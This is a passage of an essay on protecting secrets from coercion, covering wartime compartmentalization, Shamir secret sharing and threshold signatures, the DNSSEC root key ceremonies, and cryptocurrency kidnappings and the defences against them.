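The board's executive secretary, Captain Rufus Taylor, at first thought the navy might have been too strict about the holiday and the drive. He changed his mind because either trip could have taken an off-duty traveller through a Communist checkpoint or an area open to Communist incursion.

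Later rules relied more on warnings. The Director of Central Intelligence (1991) defined hazardous travel to include combat zones, listed countries, and areas where insurgents, terrorists or drug gangs made it impossible to ensure people's safety. People with SCI access could still go to these places on duty if they first submitted an itinerary and were briefed. An earlier version of the policy, released by the CIA, also allowed hazardous assignments after a briefing. The 1991 directive discouraged private trips to the listed countries, and anyone who went without approval could lose their access.

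The current Defense Department manual requires people with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) to report all foreign travel in advance and to receive either a general travel briefing or a risk-of-capture briefing. The risk-of-capture briefing covers how a captor might force or trick someone into revealing secrets, and how to avoid revealing them or limit the damage.

A wider rule covers people with clearances and others in sensitive government positions. According to *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing on the rule by ODNI, which oversees US intelligence, they must submit an itinerary and get approval before any private trip abroad. They must also report any changes within five business days of returning. ClearanceJobs' *Border Hops and Layover Jaunts* (2026) notes that this includes shopping trips to Canada or Mexico, and layovers if the traveller leaves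 the airport's transit zone. For official travel, each agency decides what its staff must report.

Today's general rules therefore require approval for private travel, but they do not bar everyone with compartmented knowledge from dangerous duty. This is probably unavoidable. The Ultra rules applied to a limited number of senior officers and specialists, whereas well over a million Americans now hold Top Secret clearances, and many of them work on military operations.

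Refusing permission for a trip protects the traveller as well as the secret. A briefing on how to resist questioning offers much less protection, because the traveller can still be detained. The danger also exists in peacetime. ClearanceJobs warns that some governments detain foreigners to gain leverage in disputes, and that people with clearances are especially attractive targets.

It also helps if an enemy cannot tell who has access. Under the Defense Department manual, the link between a named person and a compartment can be classified, as can a traveller's itinerary. Yet the same manual provides wording that job applicants can use on a résumé to say they have had SCI access, provided they don't name the compartments. This wording helps foreign intelligence services, as well as employers, find people with clearances.

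### Groves and his scientists

The rules on capture mainly restrict people's freedom to travel, but compartments can also slow down the work they are meant to protect. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bomb, complained about this. The project's head, General Leslie Groves, called compartmentalization the heart of security. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he wrote that each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". He believed this also made the project more efficient, because people concentrated on their own tasks.

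The physicist Edward Condon resigned as associate director of the Los Alamos laboratory in 1943, after about six weeks. Groves had objected when the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, discussed plutonium production with the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Condon wrote that he found the extreme concern with security morbidly depressing. Another physicist, Leo Szilard, argued after the war that compartments had delayed the bomb by more than a year by separating facts that belonged together.

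Oppenheimer won a partial exception for a regular colloquium where the scientists at Los Alamos could discuss the whole problem. Groves reluctantly tolerated it. The laboratory was on an isolated mesa behind a fence, so the army could control contact with the outside world while allowing more discussion inside.

Richard Feynman's lecture *Los Alamos from Below* gives one of the few measurements of how much secrecy slowed work. A group of young army technicians ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they completed nine in three months, nine times the rate. They became enthusiastic, worked at night and invented better methods. But Feynman had also taken charge of the group, and it had learned to run several problems at once, so learning the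 purpose of the work can't account for the whole improvement.

Feynman also described how workers at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium, did not know that storing too much of the material together could start a chain reaction, especially when it was dissolved in water. He went to the plant and explained enough of the physics for its engineers to redesign the storage. They needed this information to do their jobs safely, so under Groves's own rule they should have had it from the start, but whoever decided what they needed to know had not foreseen this.

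Groves's claim about efficiency is difficult to test because there was no second Manhattan Project, run without compartments, to compare with the first. The first atomic explosion came less than three years after he took charge, so compartments didn't cripple the work, but they may have delayed it by months. They also failed to stop Klaus Fuchs from giving the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, because he worked on its design and needed to know most of what he passed on.

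The project's compartments were more useful when it had to send someone within reach of the enemy. In 1944 the Alsos mission followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how close German scientists were to a bomb. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, was a physicist who had not worked on the American project. He explained in *Alsos* (1947) that this made him expendable, since the Germans could not have got any major bomb secrets out of him. Capture would have been no safer for Goudsmit himself, because the Germans might well have assumed that an American physicist asking about atomic research knew a great deal.

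The Japanese captured Marcus McDilda, an American fighter pilot, two days after the bombing of Hiroshima and demanded information about the atomic bomb. He knew nothing about it, but after they beat and threatened him he claimed that the United States had a hundred such bombs and would soon attack Tokyo. His interrogators sent him to Tokyo for further questioning. The move may have saved his life, because the Japanese killed other captured airmen in Osaka, where they had been holding him. The project's secrecy meant that McDilda had no real information to reveal, but it did not protect him from being beaten for it.

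### Need to know or need to share

Two American inquiries, nearly sixty years apart, blamed excessive secrecy for failures to anticipate an attack. The first concerned Magic, the intelligence American codebreakers obtained from Japanese diplomatic ciphers before Pearl Harbor. In passages reprinted by USCIB, the majority of a congressional committee complained that officials had treated the fact that the codes were broken as more important than what the messages contained. This left many policymakers in Washington "oblivious of the most pertinent information concerning Japan". The committee thought that paraphrasing would have hidden the source well enough, and that senior officials were surely as trustworthy as the many clerks, translators and technicians who already handled Magic.

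The *9/11 Commission Report* (2004) made a similar criticism of the agencies that failed to stop the attacks of September 2001. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one future hijacker, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The government did not put them on a watchlist until late August 2001. An FBI agent investigating an earlier Al Qaeda attack then asked to join the search for Mihdhar. The bureau refused because officials misunderstood the rules that separated intelligence from criminal investigations.

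The commission wanted to replace "need to know" with "need to share". It argued that need-to-know assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. A CIA officer could not easily judge what would matter to an FBI agent, whose case he might know nothing about. The commission proposed networks that agencies could search across their boundaries, with controls on individual pieces of data and records of who had looked at them.

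Wider sharing made large leaks easier. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables. The State Department had made the cables available on a shared military network and cut off that access after the leak. Defense Daily reported that a 2011 executive order required agencies to appoint a senior official to oversee the sharing of classified information and to start programmes to detect threats from their own staff.

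In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator, copied a large collection of documents from the National Security Agency. The agency responded by requiring two people for some actions that an administrator had been able to take alone, much as Sargent had done for bank vaults. Ten years later Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for the Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group. His supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job but let him keep his access.

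These leaks are good evidence for controlling what people can search and copy, but weaker evidence for returning to the separation that the commission criticised. Manning and Teixeira had access to far more than their work required, while the FBI agent in 2001 could not get information he had an obvious use for. An agency could correct both mistakes by limiting bulk access and giving investigators a quick way to ask for more.

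Neither side of this dispute has said much about coercion, since all three leakers acted voluntarily. Rules designed to limit the risk of capture would set different boundaries, because telling a secret to one more analyst in Washington adds little to that risk, while telling one more pilot or officer in a landing craft may add a great deal. The Ultra rules followed this logic by giving people near the enemy the conclusions they needed and withholding the source.

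## Split keys and passwords that cannot be recited

The Ultra rules kept people who knew the secret away from the enemy. In 1979 cryptographers published a way to divide a secret so that a captured holder of one part can reveal nothing about the whole. The method works on numbers, such as a safe combination or a cryptographic key. It could not have protected the fact that the Allies were reading German ciphers, because the people who used Ultra had to know that fact.

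### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open, but no five can. With ordinary padlocks this takes 462 locks, because every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open. Each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

Shamir replaced the locks with points on a curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. The secret is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the curve as a share. If the curve is a straight line, any two holders can work out where it crosses the axis. One holder can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. The number of shares needed to recover the secret is called the threshold, and whoever sets up the scheme can choose it.

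In the same year, George Blakley independently published another threshold scheme, which Shamir describes as somewhat less efficient. Both schemes extend the two-person control that Sargent had built into vault doors, which is equivalent to a scheme with two shares, both of them required.

### A worked example

Suppose the secret is 11, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that the numbers start again at 0 after 16, like the hours on a 17-hour clock. The person or program setting up the scheme picks a random slope, here 5, and calculates the shares from

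f(x) = 11 + 5x (modulo 17)

- Share 1 is f(1) = 16.
- Share 2 is f(2) = 21, which becomes 4.
- Share 3 is f(3) = 26, which becomes 9.

The holders of shares 1 and 3 can combine them to recover the secret. From share 1 to share 3, the line goes from 16 to 9, a change of −7, which is the same as 10 modulo 17. That is two steps, so each step adds 5. The secret is one step back from share 1, which is 16 − 5 = 11.

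Someone who holds only share 1 knows just that the secret and the slope add up to 16. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 16, 1 with a slope of 15, and so on up to 16 with a slope of 0. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was chosen at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. Real systems do the same arithmetic with far larger numbers.

Simply cutting a secret into pieces is much weaker than Shamir's secret sharing. If three bank employees each know one number of a combination such as 30-9-25, a robber who forces two of them to talk has at most 100 dial positions left to try. With a Shamir threshold of three, he would learn nothing about the combination from two shares.

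### What a coercer gets from one holder

A member of a resistance cell who talks usually leads the captors to somebody else. One share of a split secret reveals nothing about the secret, but a captive who surrenders it may still know who holds the other shares.

The captor also cannot check a share on its own. If the holder of share 3 in the example says 10 instead of 9, the captor combines it with share 1 and gets 2. When 2 fails to open the safe, he knows that somebody lied but not who, and he may punish the holder who told the truth. Cryptographers later developed schemes in which anyone can verify a share. These schemes protect honest holders from being punished for someone else's lie, but they also prevent a holder from lying safely, as voters can under a secret ballot.

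Shamir pointed out that an organisation can also replace the shares without changing the secret, by choosing a new curve that crosses the axis at the same height. With a slope of 8 instead of 5, the three shares become 2, 10 and 1. A coercer who took share 1 before the change and share 3 after it would combine 16 with 1 and get the wrong secret, 15. If holders destroy their old shares, he has to reach enough of them between one change and the next.

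Giving important people extra shares weakens this protection. Shamir suggested that a company requiring three shares to sign a cheque could give its president three, each vice-president two and other executives one. The president could then sign alone, so a coercer would need to coerce only the president.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

In Shamir's cheque example, each executive carries a magnetic card that holds a share of the company's key. The signing machine reads three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine stores no secret between uses, so Shamir saw no need to protect it against inspection.

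However, the whole key exists in the machine while it signs. Someone who tampered with the machine beforehand could copy the key and would never need the executives again. William Edson did much the same at Northampton, copying the vault key while he fitted the lock.

Threshold signatures avoid this danger. The holders produce a valid signature together, but nobody ever reassembles the key. In Schnorr signatures, a widely used type, a signer with the whole key derives a number called the challenge partly from the document, picks a fresh random number and calculates

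signature = random number + challenge × key

Because this takes only addition and multiplication, two holders can each do part of it. In the example, 10 times share 1 plus 8 times share 3 equals the secret (160 + 72 = 232, which is 11 modulo 17). Suppose the challenge is 2.

1. The holder of share 1 picks the random number 5 and calculates 5 + 2 × 10 × 16 = 325, which is 2 modulo 17.
2. The holder of share 3 picks the random number 8 and calculates 8 + 2 × 8 × 9 = 152, which is 16.
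3. Anyone can add the two results to get 18, which is 1.

A single signer with the whole key and the random number 13 (5 + 8) would have calculated 13 + 2 × 11 = 35, which is also 1. The signature is the same, but each holder sent only a number in which the random part hid their share of the key. Real schemes add steps to stop holders from cheating one another. The holders can also generate the key jointly, so that it never exists in one place.

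A coercer can still force enough holders to take part in signing. The holders no longer have to meet, so he can't seize them all in one room, but each may be able to sign at home, where a gang can hold someone for hours unnoticed.

### The key at the top of the internet's address system

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker who forges its answers can send people to a fake website, so DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let computers check them. Signatures at each level of DNS authenticate the keys of the level below, and a single root key authenticates the keys of the top level.

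IANA, the part of the non-profit ICANN that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, manages the root key. This key signs the working keys that another organisation uses to sign the root's records day to day. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the signing ceremonies usually take place four times a year, and each covers three months. The two most recent were on 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, 2026), and on 12 November in Culpeper, Virginia.

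Unlike the keys in a threshold signature scheme, the root key is stored whole, in hardware security modules. These tamper-resistant devices can sign with a key without disclosing it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven "crypto officers" to activate a module. The officers are volunteers from the technical community, independent of ICANN and of Verisign, the company that maintains the root's records. Their credentials authorise the module to use the key but contain no part of it.

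The policy does split the key that encrypts the backups. Seven other volunteers each hold one share, and recovering the key takes five of them.

| Role | Number | What each person controls |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto officer | 7 at each site | A key to a deposit box containing an activation credential |
| Recovery share holder | 7 in total | A smart card with one share of the backup key |
| Ceremony administrator | At least 2 | The guard key, which every deposit box also needs |
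| Safe controller | 4 at each site | The combination of one of the site's two safes |

The staff numbers come from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), an earlier edition of the detailed rules. It describes a signing ceremony roughly as follows:

1. The administrator and a witness enter the safe room with the two safe controllers. One controller opens the safe that contains the modules, and the other opens the safe that contains the deposit boxes.
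2. Each officer opens a deposit box together with the administrator, since it takes both their keys, and removes a credential in a sealed bag.
3. Three officers' credentials activate the module.
4. The administrator loads the list of working keys to be signed. The participants check that it is genuine, for instance by having a representative of the organisation that sent it read out its digital fingerprint.
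5. The module signs the list. The staff switch the module off, and everything goes back into sealed bags and the safes.

This takes at least nine people: the administrator, two witnesses, two safe controllers, three officers and a technician. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* explains that the organisers try to have a fourth officer present in case one of the others cannot do the job.

### Coercing the people who hold it

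The Northern Bank robbers benefited from knowing who the keyholders were. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the names and countries of all 14 crypto officers and all seven share holders. The officers' smart cards all have the same public PIN, which the policy sets at 11223344, so nobody has any reason to force an officer to reveal it.

Publishing this information makes sense because an officer can do very little outside the site. A gang that kidnaps three officers at home gets three keys to boxes in a locked safe in a guarded building. It could hold the officers' families hostage and send the officers to the next ceremony, as the Belfast gang sent McMullan and Ward to work. But the officers would only help sign a list that other people had already checked, at an event that outside auditors attend and IANA broadcasts live. To get a forged list signed, the gang would also have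 to control or deceive several members of staff. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) includes the script, recordings from three cameras and the computer logs, so a coercer can learn in advance how little one officer could do.

The share holders are also poor targets. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* recommends keeping the smart card in a deposit box at a local bank. The seven holders come from six countries, and any five of them include people from at least four. A coercer who got five shares would still need a copy of the encrypted backup, which IANA keeps in safes at both sites.

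The staff have more power than the ceremony suggests. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), they drill the boxes open on film if the officers cannot come, the boxes cannot be opened with their keys, and the existing signatures will expire before the ceremony can be rescheduled. The three-officer rule therefore depends partly on the staff obeying it. Both sites are in the United States, so American authorities might find it easier to pressure the operator than to track down officers from 13 countries. The officers and the recordings would make it hard for the operator to comply in secret, which may be their main value against a government.

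IANA accepts this weakness because losing access to the key would also be serious. It could generate a new root key, but computers worldwide would have to be updated to trust it. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, an orderly change to the current key took 21 months, from its first appearance in the root in January 2025 until it took over signing on 11 October 2026. Arends (2026), in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, counts this as only the second change of the root key since signing began in 2010. To keep the existing key usable, the recovery procedure also lets officers send in their box keys by courier and lets the operator prepare signatures further ahead if it expects a long disruption.

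### Choosing the threshold

With a higher threshold, a coercer has to reach more people. By the earlier figures for vault keyholders, attacking one holder pays only if the prize is above about 22,000. The prize must exceed about 49,000 for two holders, 60,000 / 0.9³ (about 82,000) for three, and about 169,000 for five.

The same rule also makes the key easier to lose. Suppose a coercer tries to get all seven shares and has a 30 per cent chance of getting each one, while each share has a 5 per cent chance of being lost or destroyed. If all these events are independent, the risks are as follows.

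| Shares needed | Shares that can be lost safely | Chance that the coercer gets enough | Chance that the owners lose the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 92% | Under 0.001% |
| 3 | 4 | 35% | Under 0.001% |
| 4 | 3 | 13% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 0 | 0.02% | 30% |

On these figures, requiring all seven shares almost rules out coercion, but the owners lose the key nearly one time in three. Shamir recommended a threshold just above half the number of shares, which would be four out of seven. The owners can then recover the key after losing three shares, and an opponent who has three still knows nothing about it. IANA requires five shares for its backup key, which puts more weight on secrecy. It can accept a higher risk of being unable to recover that backup because the modules at both sites hold working copies of the root key, and the shares matter only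 if all of those fail. IANA also checks every year that the holders still have their cards, and starts planning to issue new shares if more than one is lost.

Adding holders without raising the threshold makes coercion easier. If there are three shares and all are needed, the coercer in this example, who has a 30 per cent chance of getting each share, succeeds 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). With seven shares and the same threshold, he succeeds 35 per cent of the time, because he can fail with four holders and still have enough.

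Some coercers want to stop a key from being used. If the key is split into seven shares and any five can reconstruct it, they can do this by blocking three. Requiring all seven would give every holder a veto, which would make each of them worth threatening.

The figures in the table are optimistic because real events are rarely independent. A gang can seize several holders together, especially if the holders work in the same office, and a fire can destroy several shares kept in the same building. Holders who live far apart are harder to coerce at the same time, but they are harder to assemble in an emergency. In *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, IANA expects its volunteers to keep their travel documents valid so that they can reach an emergency ceremony 48 to 72 hours after its announcement.

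### A password in implicit memory

Someone who holds only one share can still be forced to hand it over. Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues (2012), in *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, tried to give people a password they could use but not reveal. They relied on implicit learning, in which someone picks up a pattern without becoming aware of it. Owano (2012), in *Neuroscience joins cryptography*, compares this to riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how.

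The training was a computer game. Circles fell down six columns, and the player had to press the key for each column just as a circle reached the bottom. Most of the circles followed a hidden, repeating sequence of 30 key presses, with random ones mixed in. After about 30 to 45 minutes, players had become better at the hidden sequence than at others, usually without realising it existed.

To log in, the user plays a shorter version of the game that contains both the trained sequence and unfamiliar ones. The computer accepts users who do clearly better on the trained sequence. An impostor should do about equally well on all of them but might do slightly better on the trained one by luck, so the test has to be long enough, and the required margin large enough, to make lucky passes rare without rejecting too many real users.

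Each sequence uses every ordered pair of different keys exactly once, so no pair stands out. About 248 billion sequences meet this condition, which gives the password a strength of about 38 bits. A captor could make the user play one candidate sequence after another and watch for better performance. But at five minutes per sequence, a year of nonstop testing would cover only about 105,000 sequences and have roughly a one in 2.4 million chance of finding the right one.

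An attacker could do much better if he could test short fragments of the sequence and piece them together. Bojinov and colleagues tested whether people could recognise such fragments, using participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants could neither recognise the fragments nor reconstruct the sequence. They still did better on the trained sequence one and two weeks later, so the memory lasted without practice. These were volunteers playing at their own computers, and fear might affect both what people can recall and how well they play.

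A coercer could also target the people who manage the computer that runs the test for the password, since that computer has to store the sequence. If he obtained the sequence, he could train himself on it in under an hour.

### Stating a secret and using it

A person who cannot state a password can still be forced to log in with it. A captor who forces the user to play the game gets whatever access the user has. Such a password would not have stopped the Northern Bank robbery, because McMullan could have logged in as usual.

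Such a password does stop a captor from taking the secret and using it later, or passing it to somebody else. Its value therefore depends on where the user can log in. If he can log in from any laptop, the captor can force him to do it at home. If he has to log in at a guarded entrance, the captor has to bring him there or control him from a distance, and a guard may notice that something is wrong.

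The effect on the user's safety is less clear. A captor who knows how the system works has no reason to torture the user for the password, and the organisation can advertise this, as banks advertised their time locks. But the captor has a reason to hold the user longer, because he needs the user for every login.

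## Kidnappings of cryptocurrency owners

The owner of a cryptocurrency fortune can usually read out the key to it, and the key works from any computer in the world. A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin exists as entries in a blockchain, a public ledger copied on thousands of computers. To make a payment, the owner signs it with a private key, which is a long secret number. Most owners keep the key in a phone app or a small device called a hardware wallet, and can restore it from a list of 12 or 24 words. Anyone who gets the words, or the device and its PIN, can move the money. Once the network has confirmed a payment, usually within an hour, nobody can reverse it.

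An owner who can transfer cryptocurrency alone is in a similar position to a bank cashier before time locks, who could open the vault alone at night. The owner is easier to rob, because the gang doesn't have to travel to a bank or carry anything away. Olejnik points out in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that there is no bank in the middle, so an attacker only has to force a transfer. Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024) note in *Investigating Wrench Attacks* that banks make it hard to force a very large payment out of someone, whereas cryptocurrency has no limit on a single transfer.

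In *Litecoin Summit 2025 How to Protect Yourself from a Wrench Attack*, Jameson Lopp (2025) describes a man whom kidnappers followed home from a cryptocurrency event he had organised in Las Vegas. They drove him into the desert, threatened to kill him and leave him there, and took $4 million. Insurance Journal's *Crypto Traders Seek Out Extra Security as Kidnappings Rise* (2025) reports that in November 2025 an armed man posing as a delivery driver stole $11 million in a San Francisco home. Lopp says owners who can move much of their wealth within a few minutes are open to coercion.

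### Counting the attacks

People in the industry call these crimes "wrench attacks", after a web comic in which criminals ignore a victim's encryption and plan to hit him with a $5 wrench until he gives up the password. Lopp, who co-founded a company that sells protection against such attacks, Casa, keeps a public list of them drawn from press and court reports. *Bitcoin 2025 Wrench Attacks* (Lopp, 2025) counts about 225 attacks and puts the attackers' success rate at 66 per cent.

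Ordekian and colleagues took almost all their cases from the same list. They kept the 105 attacks between December 2014 and October 2023 that met their own legal definition. The attackers succeeded in 70 and failed in 29, and the outcome of the other 6 was unclear. The success rate agrees with Lopp's, but the shared source means this is hardly independent confirmation. In 66 cases the attackers demanded a payment, and in 30 they demanded the means of making one, such as a key, password or device. Most attackers therefore wanted the owner to do something rather than reveal information, though a typical owner could do either.

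Many attacks never reach the press. Ordekian and colleagues also interviewed ten people, who described 11 attacks. Victims had reported only two of these to the police, and some feared that publicity would bring more attackers. Lopp infers that his list may hold only about a quarter of all attacks, but 11 cases are too few for such a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the share of attacks reported to the police could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. Six of the 11 involved only blackmail or verbal abuse, which victims probably report less often than kidnappings.

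Lopp also cites the 672 posts about physical attacks that the study found on the Bitcointalk forum as a sign of hundreds of unlisted cases. Most of those posts only discussed the subject, and just three came from victims describing an attack.

CertiK, a blockchain security firm, counted 72 incidents in its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*, 75 per cent more than in 2024. Another firm, Chainalysis, adds up the money involved. Its totals, reported in The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026), include unpaid ransoms, blocked transfers, and funds that the authorities later froze or recovered.

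| Year | Attacks on Lopp's list | Attacks counted by CertiK | Sums stolen or demanded (Chainalysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 40 | About 41 | $316 million |
| 2025 | About 60 by 11 December | 72 | $180 million |
| 2026, to about midyear | – | – | $107 million |

Attacks rose in 2025 while the combined sum fell, probably because a few very large ransom demands can make up most of a year's total. Attackers received a little over $30 million of the $107 million for 2026.

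Some of the rise in attacks may come from better counting. Lopp's automatic alerts cover only English-language news, and more people now send him cases from elsewhere. Attacks also surge after each boom in the price of Bitcoin. Nobody knows how many people own enough cryptocurrency to be worth attacking, so none of these counts gives an owner's risk. Lopp says such attacks are probably the rarest kind in the field. But better counting alone can't easily explain the threefold rise on his list between 2023 and 2025 or the severity of recent French cases.

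### The kidnapping of David Balland

David Balland co-founded Ledger, a French company that makes hardware wallets. On the morning of 21 January 2025, kidnappers seized him and his partner at their home near Vierzon, in central France, and immediately separated them. Sifted's *Ledger founder David Balland released after kidnapping in France* (2025) reports that the kidnappers then contacted another Ledger co-founder and demanded a large ransom in cryptocurrency.

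That founder was Eric Larchevêque, and the kidnappers demanded €10 million, according to ForkLog. To hurry him, they cut off one of Balland's fingers and sent Larchevêque a video of it. Investigators allowed Larchevêque to pay part of the ransom, which kept the negotiations going and helped them trace the gang. French gendarmes freed Balland on 22 January, according to *French military police rescue co-founder of €1.3bn crypto startup Ledger* (Hogg, 2025). They also rescued his partner and arrested ten people.

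The authorities then froze and confiscated most of the ransom. Nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment, but the public ledger shows where the money goes next, so an exchange can refuse to cash it. The companies behind some currencies can also block particular coins. The Northern Bank had to replace its banknotes to get a similar result. Freezing a ransom works best when somebody raises the alarm at once, and it came too late to prevent the injury to Balland's hand.

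Another suspect escaped to Spain. Spanish police arrested him near Malaga about a year later, and DL News' *Police arrest suspect in Ledger founder kidnapping case* (2026) quotes them as saying the whole gang had now been found. A Spanish court was arranging his extradition to France.

A hardware wallet protects a key from hackers by never exposing it to an internet-connected computer. It did not protect Balland, and a limit on what he could sign himself would not have either, because the gang had found someone they were not holding who could pay.

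### Relatives who hold no keys

Attackers have repeatedly seized people who had no cryptocurrency. Garcia (2026) reports that at the end of 2024, attackers in France doused an influencer's father in petrol and forced him into the boot of a car to get a ransom in cryptocurrency. Police later arrested five people. CryptoSlate lists other cases. In May 2025, a gang abducted a wealthy entrepreneur's father and cut off one of his fingers. Days later, masked men in Paris tried in daylight to seize the daughter of Pierre Noizat, who runs the exchange Paymium. In February 2026, kidnappers took a magistrate and her mother, and investigators looked into her partner's links to cryptocurrency.

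*Wrench Attacks* (2026), a post on David Rosenthal's blog, describes an American case in which six men rammed the car of Veer Chetal's parents and dragged them towards a van. The attackers wanted Chetal to hand over his share of a cryptocurrency theft.

The kidnappers meant to extract the money from someone else, so being unable to pay did not protect any of these people. Someone whose father is a hostage can still drive to a bank, collect a second key and wait at home for a withdrawal to clear. He may also keep it from the police, as the two Northern Bank officials did. Arrangements that stop an owner from paying at gunpoint therefore fail against this kind of kidnapping unless they also stop him from paying when he is free and desperate.

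### Keys in different places

A multi-signature wallet requires signatures from several keys, such as any two of three. Unlike in Shamir's secret sharing, each key is complete, and the network checks that enough of them have signed. Suppose an owner keeps one key at home and one in a bank deposit box, and a custody company holds the third. Robbers who break in at night can force him to sign with the key at home, but they then have to wait for the bank to open or persuade the company to sign, and its staff may insist on speaking to him.

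The protection depends on where the keys are kept. An owner who keeps two of them in the same desk, or remembers the words that restore them, can still be forced to pay at once. If the owner's brother holds the second key, the robbers may go to him. Ordekian and colleagues recommend these wallets but note that they are harder to set up and make it easier for owners to lose their own money.

A victim with a multi-signature wallet can prove to robbers that one key is not enough to make a payment. They can watch him sign and see that the payment still lacks a signature, and the blockchain often shows that the wallet's earlier payments needed two keys. But the robbers cannot tell from this who holds the second key or how far away it is, so they may keep hurting him in the hope that it is in the house.

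Many owners keep a small sum on their phone and require several keys to move the rest. In the earlier model, attacking one person is profitable only if the prize is above about 22,000, so a robber who knows he can get only 10,000 stays away. But he attacks if he has seen 2 million in the owner's account and doesn't know that moving it takes more than one key.

### Withdrawal delays

The best evidence for any of these defences concerns delays. In two of the 105 attacks that Ordekian and colleagues studied, victims gave in and ordered transfers from exchanges that delayed such transfers by 24 hours. The victims reported the attacks, and the exchanges stopped the payments. Two cases are too few to show how often this works, but they show that a delay can save money even after the owner has obeyed.

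If the owner can cancel a delayed transfer, attackers also have a reason to hold him until the delay ends. In an invented example where captors have a 2 per cent chance of being discovered each hour, they would remain undiscovered for 24 hours about 62 per cent of the time (0.98²⁴), but for seven days only about 3 per cent of the time. A week's delay therefore protects the money much better than a day's, but the captive could be held longer if the captors decide to try anyway.

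Some captors hold people for longer than a seven-day delay would last. In May 2025 police arrested two men in Manhattan for taking an Italian cryptocurrency trader hostage. Lopp says that the captors tortured the trader for two or three weeks, and that he gave them nothing and eventually escaped.

Owners can also lock coins on the blockchain until a chosen date. Nobody can move them earlier, even with the right key, and no company can make an exception. Much like Sargent's time lock, this stops protecting the owner from coercion once the set time arrives. It also locks out an owner who needs the money for an emergency before then.

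### Going back to the bank

Insurance Journal's *Crypto Crime Escalates With Kidnappings, Cons and Human Coercion* (2026) describes a founder who took more precautions than most by moving his cryptocurrency into vaults at four institutions. Each institution requires him to sign in person and then wait seven days, and withdrawing everything takes a month. Kidnappers would have to take him to all four institutions or trust him to go alone, and someone at any of them might notice that he was afraid.

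Rosenthal finds this ironic, since cryptocurrency was supposed to free people from having to trust institutions. Lopp tells owners that if somebody else has their keys, they have bigger problems than a wrench attack. Exchanges do get hacked, and some have collapsed with their customers' money. Lopp is probably right about owners with modest sums, whom nobody is likely to kidnap. The balance changes for an owner whose fortune is public knowledge, because a kidnapper can force him to hand over his keys, while a careful institution can refuse a suspicious withdrawal.

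Institutions that protect cryptocurrency owners can also expose them to kidnappers. Criminals bribed customer support workers in India to get data from Coinbase, the largest American exchange. The leak covered less than 1 per cent of its monthly users, but it included names, addresses and account balances, which is what a kidnapper needs to choose a victim. One of the people Ordekian and colleagues interviewed called such information a "shopping list for criminals", but governments require exchanges to collect much of it to prevent money laundering.

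### Decoy wallets and duress codes

Owners can also keep a decoy wallet, which holds a small sum they can surrender to an attacker while hiding the rest. According to D-Central, which sells Bitcoin equipment, the usual method is to have the list of words open one wallet and the same words plus a secret passphrase open a separate one. On some devices, a duress code, a second PIN for use under threat, opens the decoy instead of the real wallet.

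The decoy wallet works and has real money in it, but whether the attacker leaves depends on what he expected to find. If he has a leaked record of $2 million and the decoy holds $5,000, he knows his victim is lying. He may also look at the decoy's history on the public ledger and wonder why nobody has used it for years.

Casa calls decoys "completely speculative" because there is little evidence that they help or hurt. It warns that an owner may forget a code he has never used, and that an attacker who gets some money easily may demand more or come back later. Casa sells multi-signature wallets, which compete with decoys, but these objections are sound. It also mentions a woman who refused to give robbers her password and told them to shoot her. They took other belongings and left, but one such case doesn't justify advising others to do the same.

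### When more could always be hidden

A worse problem with hidden wallets is that even an owner with only one wallet can't prove that there isn't another. Every possible passphrase opens a valid wallet, though nearly all of these wallets are empty, and nothing on the device shows which passphrases its owner has used.

Disk encryption has the same difficulty. VeraCrypt, a free program, lets a user create an encrypted volume, which works like a locked folder, and hide a second one in its empty space. The program fills empty space with random data, and encrypted data looks random too, so someone who has the first password can't tell whether a second volume exists. This helps a person with something to hide, but a person who has only an ordinary volume and gives up its password can't prove to an interrogator that there isn't a second one, which is the trap Assange described for Alice.

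A voter under the secret ballot has no proof to give a coercer, but an owner can still hand over a hidden wallet, and the attacker will know the money is real when it arrives. The attacker may therefore have good reason to keep coercing the owner.

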